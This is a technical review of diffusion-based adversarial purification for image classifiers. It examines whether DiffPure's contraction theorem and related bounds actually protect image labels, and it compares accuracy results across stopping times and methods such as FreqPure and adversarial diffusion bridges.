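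FID differs from KL divergence, and Yuezhang and Wei had so few images that they had to use a reduced set of 768 features. FID also reflects flaws that the purifier introduces into both clean and attacked images, which have little to do with the attack. So the theorem can be true even if FID moves in the opposite direction. They also tried measuring the distance between purified and clean images in CLIP, a network that represents what a picture shows. That distance grew as the noise level and robustness increased, so it was no better as a predictor.

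### Which perturbations shrink

The denoiser compresses nearby images together because the score around common images points inwards from many sides, so two nearby images that follow it move towards each other. The strength of this effect depends on the direction. Photographs vary a great deal in some directions, such as overall brightness or the position of large shapes, and hardly at all in most others. Yuezhang and Wei cite an estimate that images vary substantially in about 30 directions for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs much like CIFAR-10, and 45 for ImageNet. Researchers call these directions "on-manifold" and the rest "off-manifold".

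For Gaussian data, the earlier worked example gives the strength of the effect. With the draws fixed, noising and exact reversal together multiply a perturbation along a direction in which clean images have variance C by

r = αC / (αC + 1 − α).

At t = 0.1, r is 0.90 for a variance of 1 and 0.08 for a variance of 0.01. Suppose that 40 of the 3,072 directions have a variance of 1 and the others have a variance of 0.01. A random perturbation has only about 1% of its squared length in the 40 high-variance directions, so purification reduces its total length to 13% of the original. A perturbation that lies entirely in those 40 directions keeps 90% of its length. An attacker who can differentiate through the purifier can search for directions in which perturbations shrink less, so random noise can shrink far more than an adversarial perturbation of the same length.

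The same model explains why DDIM compresses less than DDPM. The deterministic process moves only half as far along the score at each step, so the multiplier becomes √r, or 0.28 instead of 0.08 in the narrow directions. But the model fails for the reverse-only sampler. Skipping the forward noise should make compression slightly weaker, by a factor of 1/√α, but in the experiments it made compression stronger. The reason must be how the trained network responds to an image with less noise than its training images had at the same timestep.

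Yuezhang and Wei tracked a random perturbation through a real diffusion model. It shrank quickly at first, then more slowly as what remained came to lie mostly in the on-manifold directions. They note that the details differ from the Gaussian prediction.

Their predictions of robust accuracy put a limit on how much attackers gain from this. The predictions used compression rates measured on random perturbations, so they would have been far too high if real attacks survived as well as the 90% in the example. They were too high by only two percentage points for DDPM and six for reverse-only, and about right for DDIM. The classifier may be harder to fool in the on-manifold directions, where changes tend to be visible in the picture. The 40 short steps may also have been too few to find the best of these directions.

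The denoiser brings nearby images together on average over directions and starting images, but it can push them apart locally. *When Does Diffusion Purification Amplify Perturbations?*, a 2026 ICML paper, tracks clean and attacked images through the reverse process, using the same noise for both. The two paths first move apart, then come partly back together. A disturbance early in the reverse process tends to affect the output more than a late one.

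Nguyen and colleagues' example of two clusters, at 1 and −1, shows how such a divergence can arise. At t = 0.1, few noised points lie near zero. The score there points outwards, towards the nearer cluster, so the reverse process drives apart two points on either side of zero. A purifier is least likely to compress images between two classes, which are the ones an attacker would most like to reach.

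### Smoothing and redirecting

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026), Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested how each pixel responds to noise in eight purifiers. They added random noise to photographs, moving every pixel value up or down by 16/255, and recorded how the purified output changed. They used five noise patterns per image and averaged ten purification runs for each. They labelled a location "purified" if the output there changed by no more than 2/255 every time, and "smooth" if it always changed by more than that and in the same direction, even though the noise there had gone both ways. They counted all other locations as sensitive.

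They conclude that purifiers rarely undo a perturbation. More locations were smooth, meaning the output moved in a consistent direction, than purified, meaning it returned to what it had been. Stronger purifiers left fewer sensitive locations. Diffusion purifiers also made large, structured changes to clean images, whereas simple filters and JPEG compression mostly left them unchanged. These results fit the view that nearby images collapse around an anchor some distance from the original.

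The evidence is fairly thin. The maps cover 100 images and use random noise, not attacks, and Wang and colleagues base the finding on the maps without giving percentages. The "smooth" label is also less reliable for random purifiers, because all five comparisons use the same baseline, an average of only ten runs. If a purifier ignored the noise completely, the baseline would still be the highest or lowest of the six averages a third of the time, giving all five differences the same sign. The 2/255 threshold removes some of these false cases, but probably not all.

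Their attack experiments show more directly that some perturbations survive. Using 500 images and a budget of 4/255, they computed perturbations on other systems and tested them on DiffPure, without access to DiffPure itself. Perturbations computed on the bare classifier made DiffPure fail on 6.0% of images, barely more than the 4.8% it got wrong with no attack. Computing them through a simple averaging filter raised the failure rate only to 7.4%, but computing them through a DDIM purifier with just three denoising steps raised it to 63.6%. Perturbations that pass through a crude diffusion purifier therefore often pass through a much more thorough one, as one would expect if both leave many of the same directions uncompressed.

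## Whether closeness of two distributions protects a particular image

The contraction theorem compares two distributions of images, but a defence has to correctly label each image an attacker submits. For the theorem to support this defence, its conditions must hold, the two distributions must be close at the stopping time Nie and colleagues use, and that closeness must protect the image's label. The first requirement is easy to meet, but the other two are not.

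### The conditions of the theorem

Nie and colleagues assume that the densities p_t and q_t are smooth and fall off quickly far from the data. Klartag and Ordentlich (2024), in *The strong data processing inequality under the heat flow*, rigorously prove the same formula for the rate. They add noise without shrinking the image, but shrinking does not affect the KL divergence. They assume that the divergence is finite at the start and that, under the second distribution, the fourth power of an image's length has a finite average (a finite fourth moment).

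Pixel values are bounded, so the fourth moment is always finite, but the divergence KL(p ‖ q) is often infinite. This happens whenever clean images occur in places where attacked images never do, for example when an attacker pushes every photograph slightly off the thin set of natural images. The theorem then has no finite starting value from which the divergence can decrease.

Starting slightly after t = 0 avoids this problem, because Gaussian noise gives every point some density. The earlier bound αD²/(2(1 − α)) is finite at every t above 0. For the full CIFAR-10 budget, it is about 55,000 at t = 0.001 and 52 at t = 0.1. The theorem therefore still holds, but the divergence may remain large even after falling by a very large proportion.

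### A direction without a rate

Nie and colleagues conclude from the theorem that there is a smallest time t* at which the divergence drops below any chosen tolerance. Because p_t and q_t both approach the same Gaussian, such a time exists before t = 1 if the tolerance is not too strict. But nothing of the picture may be left by then, and the theorem does not single out t* = 0.1.

Klartag and Ordentlich study the missing rate. They fix the second distribution and ask what share of the divergence can survive noise of variance s, in the worst case over all possible first distributions. Their upper limit is

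1 / (1 + s/C),

where C is the log-Sobolev constant of the fixed distribution. For a Gaussian, C is the variance in the widest direction. In the earlier worked example that variance was 0.01. At t = 0.1, s is 0.116, so the limit is 0.08, which is exactly the share that remained. If the widest direction has a variance of 1 instead, as much as 90% of the divergence can survive the same noise.

For data in separate clumps, the constant is infinite and the limit guarantees no reduction. Suppose cats and dogs form two distant clumps, and compare a balanced collection with one that is 60% cats. Moderate noise blurs each clump but does not merge them, so the difference in proportions remains almost unchanged. The divergence caused by a real adversarial attack may shrink much faster than the divergence caused by a change in proportions, but the theorem applies the same inequality to both, so it does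 not give a faster rate for attacks.

Klartag and Ordentlich also prove that the share of divergence surviving the noise in the worst case is at least the fraction of the data's variance that the best possible denoiser can recover from the noised version. This is a problem for purifiers. If a denoiser can restore 90% of the variance among clean images, some other distribution keeps at least about 90% of its divergence from the clean distribution.

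### A circle on which the divergence is always zero

The theorem does not involve labels or classifiers, and an example shows why this matters. Points are spread evenly around a circle with a circumference of 1. Class A occupies the half from 0 to 0.5, class B occupies the other half, and a classifier labels every clean point correctly. The attacker then shifts every point by ε = 0.05 in the same direction.

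The shifted points are still spread evenly, so q equals p. Adding the same noise to both keeps p_t equal to q_t, so the KL divergence is zero at every time. Yet the points that were in the last 0.05 of each half have crossed into the other half, and the classifier mislabels 2ε, or 10%, of all points. With ten classes on ten equal arcs, it would mislabel half. A purifier that adds a little noise and returns each point to roughly its shifted position would leave most of these errors uncorrected.

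One could object that a point that crosses the boundary has changed class. Robustness tests use the label the image had before the attack, but the objection has some merit. If an attack never changes the true class and q equals p exactly, the set of images the classifier gets wrong has the same probability under both distributions, so attacked images are no more likely to be misclassified than clean ones.

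That reply fails when the distributions become close only after noise is added. Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs by one number that people do not notice, which is 0 for every clean cat and 1 for every clean dog. An attacker nearly swaps the two classes by changing the number to 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for dogs. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 then brings the clean and attacked distributions close together when labels are ignored, with a KL divergence of at most 0.02 and a total variation of at most 0.08. But with its threshold at 0.5, the classifier labels 84% of the noised clean numbers correctly and only 21% of the noised attacked ones.

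### Adding the labels

The repair is to compare clean cats with attacked cats, clean dogs with attacked dogs, and so on. Write π_y for the share of images in class y, and p_t^y and q_t^y for the noised distributions of clean and attacked images whose original label was y. The contraction theorem and the data-processing inequality hold for any two distributions, so both apply within each class. Adding up over the classes gives

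clean accuracy − robust accuracy ≤ Σ π_y · TV(p_t*^y, q_t*^y),

where TV is total variation and both accuracies are for purified images. On the circle before any noise, the total variation within each class is 0.1, which matches the 10% of points lost. In the example with cats and dogs it is 0.63, and the accuracy falls by 63 percentage points.

This repaired version of the argument is valid, and it is the one a defender needs. Yuezhang and Wei found that robustness does not track the FID between purified and clean images, but their FID compared whole collections of images without regard to labels. Their result therefore counts more against the original argument than against the repaired one.

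The repair does not give the size of the right-hand side. Computing it directly would require densities in 3,072 dimensions, but measured accuracies set a minimum, because the total variation must be at least as large as the accuracy loss it bounds. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that DiffPure had 90.49% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 45.83% under the paper's attack. The average total variation within classes at t* = 0.1, the stopping time DiffPure uses, must therefore be at least about 0.45, so for that attack the distributions of clean and attacked images of the same class are not close.

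A small loss of accuracy would not be enough either, because the bound is relative to clean accuracy after purification. At t = 1, accuracy is almost the same on purified clean images and purified attacked images because the classifier is guessing on both. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) uses the contraction inequality to argue against purification on these grounds. The inequality also applies to clean test images that differ slightly from the training data but that the classifier would label correctly without purification. Purification pulls these images towards the training distribution and away from their own, which may cause new mistakes.

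The bound is also an average over images. A loss of five percentage points could mean that every image fails one time in twenty, or that one image in twenty fails every time. In the second case, an attacker who can choose which image to submit could pick one that always fails.

### One image at DiffPure's setting

Comparing each image only with its own attacked copy removes the averaging. The earlier formulas for two Gaussians then apply, where s is again the distance between the means, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The figures below are for a perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 allowed, which gives it a length of 3.48 on the −1 to 1 scale.

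| Time t | Image multiplied by | Distance s | KL divergence | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.985 | 20.0 | 199 | 1.000 |
| 0.10 | 0.947 | 10.2 | 52 | 0.9999997 |
| 0.15 | 0.887 | 6.7 | 22 | 0.999 |
| 0.30 | 0.630 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 0.84 |
| 0.50 | 0.281 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 0.72 | 0.073 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

At t* = 0.1 the KL divergence is 52 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and the total variation is within a millionth of 1. Someone who knew the image and the perturbation could tell whether a noised version came from the clean or the attacked image, with about one error in six million attempts. Reducing the total variation to 0.1 would take noise up to about t = 0.72, where the picture has only 7% of its original contrast and is mostly noise. At t* = 0.1, the total variation is below 0.1 only if the attacker changes each value by less than about 0.2/255, which is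 a fifth of one brightness step and a fortieth of the usual budget.

Other settings are hardly better. Real attacks tend to be shorter than the maximum. Yuezhang and Wei measured one with a length of 1.08, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which gives a KL divergence of 20 and a total variation of 0.998. For attacks with an l2 budget of 0.5, Nie and colleagues stop at t* = 0.075, where the total variation is 0.95. In their ImageNet setting, with a 224 by 224 photograph, a budget of 4/255 and t* = 0.15, s is about 23.

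Wu and colleagues state a guarantee for a single image and its attacked copy, in the form used in differential privacy. The probability of any event for the attacked image is at most e^ε times its probability for the clean image, plus a remainder δ. Here ε and δ are numbers, not a shift or a perturbation. They correctly prove that δ shrinks with every step of noise, but at DiffPure's setting δ is still above 0.999999 when ε is 1. Reducing δ to one half would require e^ε to be about 10²², which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

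A total variation near 1 makes the guarantee empty, because the bound then allows accuracy to fall from 100% to nearly 0%. The perturbation may still fail to fool the classifier. Total variation measures how well the best possible test can tell the two distributions apart, and that test is designed with the perturbation known and measures only along its direction. A purifier followed by a classifier is built to recognise animals and vehicles, and may be almost insensitive to changes in that direction.

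Nie and colleagues computed attacks on the bare classifier and then ran the attacked images through DiffPure. The bare classifier got none of these images right. With DiffPure in front, it got 89.58% right, about the same as the 89.02% it scores on clean images. On ImageNet, the figures were 67.01% for attacked images and 67.79% for clean ones. The perturbations had the same budgets as before, so the noise had not hidden them in the statistical sense, but they no longer affected the label.

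The KL divergence between the noised pair also depends only on the length of the perturbation. A random pattern that moves each value up or down by 8/255 has the same divergence of 52, and random patterns of that size rarely fool even an undefended classifier. The divergence therefore cannot be used to tell a harmful perturbation from a harmless one, before or after the noise.

### Bounds on the distance to the original

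Nie and colleagues do have a theorem about single images. Their Theorem 3.2 limits the distance between a clean image x and the purified version x̂ of its attacked copy. With probability at least 1 − η,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + σK + γS,

where δ is again the perturbation, σ² is (1 − α)/α at the stopping time, and γ is half the total of β up to that time. S is twice the greatest length that the network's score can have. For an image with d values, K is √(2d + 4√(d ln(1/η)) + 4 ln(1/η)).

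The first term is the whole perturbation, undiminished. The other two are zero when t* is zero and grow with the amount of noise, so the bound is smallest when the defender does nothing at all. On CIFAR-10 with t* = 0.1 and 95% confidence, σ is 0.340 and K is 80.9. The first two terms add up to

3.5 + 27.5 = 31.0,

compared with a perturbation of 3.5. The average distance that Yuezhang and Wei measured after purification is about 7.3 on the same scale.

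The score term makes the bound even looser. In the earlier Gaussian model with 40 wide and 3,032 narrow directions, a typical score has a length of about 550 near t = 0. S would then be at least 1,100, and the last term at least 60. The whole bound would exceed 90, while an all-black image and an all-white one are only 111 apart.

The bound behaves this way because of how the proof splits up the reverse process. One part enlarges the image and adds fresh noise, and the other part follows the score. The enlargement exactly cancels the shrinking from the forward process, so it restores the perturbation to full size, and the forward and reverse noise accumulate on top of it. Only the score can remove any of this. But the proof uses nothing about the score except its maximum length, and assumes in effect that it pushes in the worst possible direction. The denoiser thus enters the calculation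 purely as a source of error. (The proof also overlooks that the enlargement acts on what the score has already contributed. The factor γ should be e^γ − 1, which is about 3% larger at t* = 0.1.)

Nie and colleagues present the two theorems as a trade-off, with Theorem 3.1 as a reason for more noise and Theorem 3.2 as a reason for less. The trade-off may well be real, since robust accuracy in their experiments rises and then falls as t* grows. But the theorems do not show which t* balances the two, because one concerns a divergence between distributions, the other concerns a distance for a single image, and neither involves a label.

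Zollicoffer and colleagues have corresponding results for purifiers with discrete steps. They treat the noised image as a message received over a noisy channel and ask how well anyone could reconstruct what was sent. The expected distance from the purified image to the clean one lies between

(best possible reconstruction error) − ‖δ‖ and (best possible reconstruction error) + (network error) + ‖δ‖.

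The message in this analysis is the attacked image, and the perturbation enters only through the triangle inequality at the end. A purifier with no reconstruction error would therefore return the attacked image, perturbation included. The lower limit is a useful warning that noise causes unavoidable damage, but the formula for the best possible error applies to a signal that is either 1 or −1, so it does not give the value for photographs.

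To protect individual images, a measure of closeness must pair each output with its input. *Consistency Purification* (2024) uses such a measure, the average distance between an image and its own purified version. In the circle example, the average distance between each point and its shifted copy is 0.05, although the KL divergence is zero. By Markov's inequality, the probability that an image moves more than r is at most the average distance divided by r. If the average is about 3.6 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, as Yuezhang and Wei found for slightly perturbed CIFAR-10 images, at most half of the images can move more than 7.2. Unlike the contraction theorem, this bound applies to particular images, but it does not protect their labels, because much smaller changes can fool a classifier. The earlier condition of Xiao and colleagues does protect the label, but only for originals that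 are common enough.

### A denoiser trained on other images

Li and colleagues also object that the reverse process learned to turn noised clean images, drawn from p_t*, back into clean ones, but under attack it receives draws from q_t*. DiffPure works as intended only if the two distributions are close enough that the difference doesn't affect the network. Li and colleagues argue that the distributions often aren't that close, and that adding enough noise to make them so would destroy the image.

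The distribution-level argument already includes part of this objection. The earlier bound on the purifier's output has two terms, KL(p_t* ‖ q_t*) and the network's error on noised clean images. The mismatch is the first term, the remaining divergence that the theorem leaves unquantified, so it is not an additional source of error. Li and colleagues infer from earlier work on the difference between clean and attacked images that the mismatch is large, but they do not measure it after noise is added.

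The size of KL(p_t* ‖ q_t*) depends heavily on how perturbations vary between images. In the same Gaussian model at t* = 0.1, with a perturbation of the full length spread over the narrow directions, the divergence is about 48 if the attacker adds the same perturbation to every image. That is almost as large as for a single pair. If each image gets its own random perturbation of that length, the divergence is only about 0.7, because the attack looks like a small amount of extra noise. Real attacks differ between images but are far from random, so their divergence could fall anywhere in between.

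Li and colleagues also derive a formula that makes the problem clear for one image. Suppose the purifier takes a single step, using the network's estimate ε̂ of the noise ε in the noised attacked image. The output is

x̂ = x + δ + σ(ε − ε̂).

If the network predicts the added noise exactly, the last term vanishes and the output is the attacked image. To return the clean image, the network must predict ε + δ/σ, which wrongly includes the perturbation as part of the noise. Purification succeeds to the extent that the prediction contains this error.

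There is some reason to expect that closeness of the two distributions protects a particular image. At t* = 0.1, the vector δ/σ has a length of 10.2, while ordinary noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 55.4, give or take 0.7. If the two point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of 56.4, which is not unusual for ordinary noise. A noised attacked image can therefore be consistent with the original clean image plus slightly unusual noise. But it can also be consistent with a noised version of some other clean image that lies in the direction of the perturbation, and an attacker who knows the network will look for perturbations that make the network treat the image as a noised version of that other one.

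Li and colleagues address this by training the network on the inputs it will receive. Their adversarial diffusion bridge model starts from an existing diffusion model and continues training for about a tenth of the original number of steps. They compute perturbations that make a classifier mislabel the denoised image, add them to the training images, and train the network to predict the noise together with a share of the perturbation. That share is the whole perturbation at the stopping time and falls to zero as the reverse process approaches a clean image.

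| CIFAR-10 accuracy | DiffPure | Bridge model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 92.5% | 91.9% |
| Per-pixel attack, 8/255 | 42.2% | 47.7% |
| l2 attack, length 1 | 60.8% | 63.3% |
| l1 attack (sum of absolute changes up to 12) | 44.3% | 49.6% |

The training used only per-pixel perturbations, so the gains against the other two attacks suggest that the network learned something general about perturbations. Liu and colleagues obtained a similar improvement by training a denoiser on reshaped perturbations. When Li and colleagues generated the training perturbations without the classifier, the average over the three attacks dropped from 53.5% to 50.1%, close to DiffPure's 49.1%. The resemblance between training inputs and real attacks therefore seems to matter, as the mismatch argument implies.

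Still, the gap between clean and robust accuracy under the per-pixel attack shrinks only from 50 to 44 percentage points. Either the training perturbations, computed in three steps, are a poor match for those of a 200-step attack, or most of the failures have another cause.

Adding more noise also narrows the mismatch. When Li and colleagues raised the number of forward steps from 100 to 150, using the ordinary diffusion model and a deterministic sampler, robust accuracy rose from 42.16% to 49.02%. The total variation for a full-budget pair is above 0.999 at both settings, so it gives practically no guarantee for a single image at either, even though measured robustness differs by about seven points.

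Li and colleagues prove that if their training loss reached zero, a one-step purifier would return the clean image exactly. They contrast this with Theorem 3.2, whose bound is always at least the length of the perturbation. But no network can reach zero loss, because many different originals could produce the same noised image. Even the best possible network can only return an average of those originals, and if some of them belong to another class, the average may be classified wrongly.

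## Whether noise can remove the perturbation and keep the class

Purification works only if noise hides the difference between a clean image of a cat and an attacked one while preserving the difference between a cat and a dog. The contraction theorem applies to both differences, because it holds for any two starting distributions. If p is the distribution of clean cat images and q is the distribution of clean dog images, every further step of noise also makes cats and dogs harder to tell apart.

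### The theorem applied to two classes

If cats and dogs are equally common, the best possible classifier of noised images is right with probability

½ (1 + TV(p_t^cat, p_t^dog)).

By the data-processing inequality, this probability can only fall as t increases. With more than two classes, the natural measure is mutual information, the amount that a noised image reveals about its label:

I_t = Σ π_y · KL(p_t^y ‖ p_t).

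Here π_y and p_t^y are again the share and the noised distribution of class y, and p_t is the noised distribution of all classes together. Each term compares two distributions that receive the same noise, so each term falls as t increases. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so if every image has one unambiguous label, I_t starts at ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. It is almost zero by t = 1.

The reverse process cannot restore lost information about the label, because it has only the noised image to work from. An ordinary classifier may recognise the purified image more easily than the noisy one, but only because denoising puts the remaining information into a form the classifier can use.

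The repaired version of the argument protects accuracy only if the total variation distance between clean and attacked images of the same class is small. A defender therefore needs a noise level that makes this distance small while keeping the distance between classes large. The theorem guarantees that both distances decrease as noise increases, but not that such a level exists.

Gaussian noise has the same strength in every direction, so adding more of it weakens the difference between an image and its attacked copy by the same factor as the difference between an image of a cat and an image of a dog. If the perturbation is removed and the class is kept, it must be because the difference between classes is much larger than the perturbation, or because the denoiser has learned which differences occur among real images.

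### Two classes ten units apart

Suppose there is only one image of a cat and one of a dog, 10 units apart. The best classifier of noised images places its boundary halfway between them, so its error rate is Φ(−5/σ). To reduce the total variation between the noised versions of an image and its attacked copy to 0.10, σ must be about four times the length of the perturbation. The last column of the table gives the error rate when the attacker pushes each image straight towards the other.

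| Perturbation length | Noise σ for a total variation of 0.10 | Error on clean images | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 4 | 10.6% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 8 | 26.6% | 35.4% |
| 3 | 12 | 33.8% | 43.4% |
| 5 | 20 | 40.1% | 50.0% |

Protecting against a perturbation of length 1 in this way causes an error rate of about one in ten on clean images. For a perturbation of length 3, the error rate is one in three, compared with 50% for guessing. The error rate depends only on the ratio of the gap between the classes to the length of the perturbation. To keep it below 1%, the gap must be about 19 times as long as the perturbation. The longest permitted perturbation on CIFAR-10 has length 3.48 on the −1 to 1 scale, so two classes would have to be about 65 units apart, while an all-black and an all-white image are only 111 apart. This is why hiding such a perturbation completely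 takes noise up to about t = 0.72, where little of the picture remains.

The example also shows that a defence can work without hiding the perturbation. A push of length 3 cannot cross a boundary 5 units away, so the halfway classifier makes no errors without noise. Purification is meant for classifiers with a weakness elsewhere. Suppose a classifier mislabels the cat after a push of length 3 at right angles to the line between the two images. A denoiser built from both images returns whichever is likelier, and that depends only on the position along the line. The sideways push therefore has no effect on the denoiser's output at any noise level.

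This denoiser does better with less noise, even against a push along the line. At σ = 2 it returns the wrong image 0.6% of the time without an attack and 15.9% after a push of length 3, compared with 33.8% and 43.4% at σ = 12. The total variation at σ = 2 is 0.55, so the guarantee for arbitrary classifiers is weak, but this denoiser compensates because the two images are built into it. A denoiser for real photographs cannot have every possible image built into it, and with too little noise it changes the input only slightly, so it needs some noise to move an attacked image far enough.

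### Accuracy at different stopping times

Nie and colleagues measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 by varying the stopping time. Accuracy on clean images fell steadily as t* grew, while robust accuracy rose at first and then fell under each of three attacks. The best t* was about 0.075 for attacks with an l2 budget of 0.5, 0.1 for per-pixel attacks, and 0.15 for StAdv, an attack that shifts parts of the image slightly instead of changing brightness. (Their text gives the first two values the other way round, but their main tests use this order, and it fits their comment that the l2 attack disturbs images least.)

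In another of their tests, raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02% and raised robust accuracy from 77.43% to 81.40%. The attack used only an approximate gradient for the purifier, so the robust figures are too high, but the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is still clear.

Pei and colleagues report a similar sweep for DiffPure on ImageNet, with attacks that change each pixel by up to 4/255. The last two columns are calculated from their results.

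| Stopping time t* | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap in points | Robust accuracy as a share of clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 73.96% | 40.63% | 33.3 | 55% |
| 0.3 | 72.85% | 48.24% | 24.6 | 66% |
| 0.4 | 61.71% | 41.67% | 20.0 | 68% |

The gap between clean and robust accuracy keeps shrinking as noise increases, which is consistent with the noise further weakening the perturbation. But robust accuracy falls when the noise level rises from 0.3 to 0.4, because clean accuracy drops by 11 points. Too much noise therefore makes purification fail by removing the class. Part of the shrinking gap could also come from a weaker attack, since a longer reverse process makes the attacker's gradients harder to compute.

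How much noise a class can withstand depends on the features that distinguish it. Nie and colleagues also purified celebrity portraits from CelebA-HQ for a classifier that detects eyeglasses. At t* = 0.5, where the image keeps only 28% of its contrast, the classifier was right on 93.77% of clean portraits and 90.63% of portraits attacked with a budget of 16/255. Eyeglasses cover a large area of a portrait, and the denoiser has learned a strong prior over faces, so both possible sources of selectivity contribute here. However, this attack also used an approximate gradient.

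### The point at which the class changes

In the ImageNet sweep, clean accuracy barely changed between t* = 0.2 and 0.3 and then fell steeply. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, studied this kind of abrupt change without adversarial attacks. They noised 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class, to various points of a 1,000-step process and ran the reverse process back to the start. They passed each original and its regenerated image through ConvNeXt, an image-recognition network, and compared the network's responses layer by layer. The early layers respond to edges and textures, and the last layer gives the scores for each class.

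With little noise, only details changed and the class stayed the same. Near the middle of the process, similarity dropped sharply in the class scores but declined smoothly in the early layers. Beyond that point, similarity was highest in the early layers. In one example, a leopard became a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. In another, a car became a sofa with armrests shaped like the car's headlights.

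Small details start to change before the class does, but some of them outlast it, so being small and local is not enough to make a feature disappear first. This complicates the idea that noise removes small local structures before the large shapes that define a class. The finding does not show that adversarial perturbations also persist, because they are far weaker than a detail such as a black spot.

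Sclocchi and colleagues explain the abrupt change with a tree-shaped model of images. A class label produces a few large parts, each part produces a few smaller parts, and so on down to the visible symbols. In one of their settings, every symbol comes from an alphabet of 32 and can produce any of eight pairs of symbols one level below, so only 256 of the 1,024 possible pairs are valid. When noise obscures some visible symbols, the best possible denoiser uses the restriction on pairs to correct errors, because a wrong symbol usually forms an invalid pair with its neighbour.

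Let p be the average probability that the denoiser gives to the correct symbol at one level. One level up it is approximately

p′ = [p² + ¼ · (7/255) · (1 − p²)] / [p² + ¼ · (1 − p²)].

The p² terms cover the case in which both symbols of a pair are right, and the other terms cover wrong pairs that happen to be valid. If p = 0.35 at the bottom, applying the formula ten times gives the correct class a probability of 97%. If p = 0.25, the result is 3%, which is no better than a random guess among 32 classes. The threshold is p = 0.29. Slightly more noise at the bottom can therefore make an almost certain class unrecoverable, while the visible symbols become only a little less certain.

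The model has a threshold when the number of symbols in a spelling, multiplied by the share of strings that are valid, is below one. Here the product is 2 × ¼ = 0.5. If the product is above one, errors at the bottom spread upwards and even light noise destroys the class.

For purification, the model suggests that noise below the threshold may do little to obscure an image's class, because many small parts of the image jointly identify it. However, the calculation assumes that errors are independent. An attacker can change a symbol and its neighbour together so that they form a valid pair, and the neighbour then supports the wrong symbol instead of helping to correct it.

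A follow-up paper, *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues, 2024), predicts that changes come in connected blocks, which are largest at the class transition. It reports this pattern in a language model that masks and restores words, and a qualitatively similar one in ImageNet photographs. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) describes the transition as confirmed in both images and language. Near the threshold, a purifier can therefore replace whole parts of a picture with plausible parts of something else, rather than just leave scattered flaws.

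### Comparing noise levels between schedules

The amount of noise at the middle of the process depends on the schedule. At the midpoint, α is 0.079 on the usual schedule and 0.49 on another common schedule, where α follows a cosine curve. The right basis for comparison is the signal-to-noise ratio α/(1 − α), which applies to image components with a variance of one and equals 1/σ².

| Setting | Noise as the schedule expresses it | Signal-to-noise ratio | Equivalent t on the usual schedule |
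|---|---|---|---|
| Zollicoffer and colleagues, one loop | 20 of 1,000 steps | 172 | 0.02 |
| DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | t* = 0.1 | 8.6 | 0.10 |
| Midpoint, cosine schedule | half of all steps | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| DiffPure on ImageNet, best value above | t* = 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Midpoint, usual schedule | half of all steps | 0.086 | 0.50 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | σ = 16 | 0.004 | 0.74 |

The two midpoints differ by a factor of eleven. In the ImageNet sweep, the classifier still recognised 72.85% of clean images at a ratio of 0.66 and 61.71% at 0.24. A sharp change of class near the midpoint therefore fits the usual schedule much better than the cosine one. Image size also matters, because a large photograph has many pixels for each visible shape and can keep its class at a ratio that would make a CIFAR-10 thumbnail unrecognisable.

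### Keeping the low frequencies

Pei and colleagues treat the loss of class as a problem of frequency. They describe each wave pattern in an image by its amplitude (how strong it is) and its phase (where its peaks lie), which carries much of the information about shape. They prove that forward noise disturbs both at every frequency, and increasingly so as t grows. For the phase, the variance of the disturbance is

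1/√(1 − 1/S²) − 1,

where S is the ratio of the pattern's amplitude to that of the noise.

They conclude from this that existing purifiers damage all frequencies indiscriminately. The formula supports a milder claim, since the variance is 0.005 at S = 10 and about 30 times as large, 0.155, at S = 2. Low frequencies are strong in photographs, so they are damaged much less than high ones. The corresponding formula for amplitude is an approximation that fails for weak patterns in heavy noise. For an amplitude of 1 at t = 0.5, it gives an impossible variance of −0.21, so it cannot establish a steady increase over the whole process.

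At each reverse step, FreqPure replaces the low-frequency amplitudes of the predicted clean image with those of the attacked input and keeps its low-frequency phases within a set distance of the input's. The diffusion model supplies the rest. On CIFAR-10, FreqPure's accuracy was 92.19% on clean images and 59.39% under projected gradient descent with a perturbation budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, the corresponding accuracies were 71.88% and 59.77%, compared with 72.85% and 48.24% for DiffPure at its best stopping time.

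The attacks were adaptive because they went through the purifier, but they computed gradients from a shortened reverse process instead of the real one. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that accurate gradients remain difficult to compute for their method and for earlier ones.

FreqPure also falls outside the contraction argument. The data-processing inequality bounds the purified output only if the reverse process receives nothing except the noised image. FreqPure uses the attacked image again after noising, so the relevant divergence is the one between the distributions before noising, which contraction has not reduced. Low-frequency perturbations can bypass the noise altogether. The defence relies on the observation that current attacks do most of their damage at high frequencies, but an attacker who knows the defence has good reason to use low frequencies instead.

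In *MANI-Pure*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) try to make the forward noise selective. They divide the input's spectrum into bands, give larger weights to bands with low average amplitude, and convert the weights into a map with one value per pixel. They then multiply ordinary Gaussian noise by this map. This is meant to put more noise into the weak high frequencies, where they found most of the perturbation.

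As described, however, the procedure does not do this. Multiplying independent noise by a map makes the noise stronger in some parts of the image than in others, but its expected power is the same at every frequency (the sum of the squared map values). Any benefit would therefore have to come from where the noise is stronger in the image. The measured benefit was small on CIFAR-10 with a CLIP classifier, where the new noise alone raised clean accuracy from 86.52% to 87.30% and robust accuracy from 85.55% to 86.33%. Adding FreqPure raised them to 94.14% and 91.02%, but FreqPure alone produced most of that gain.

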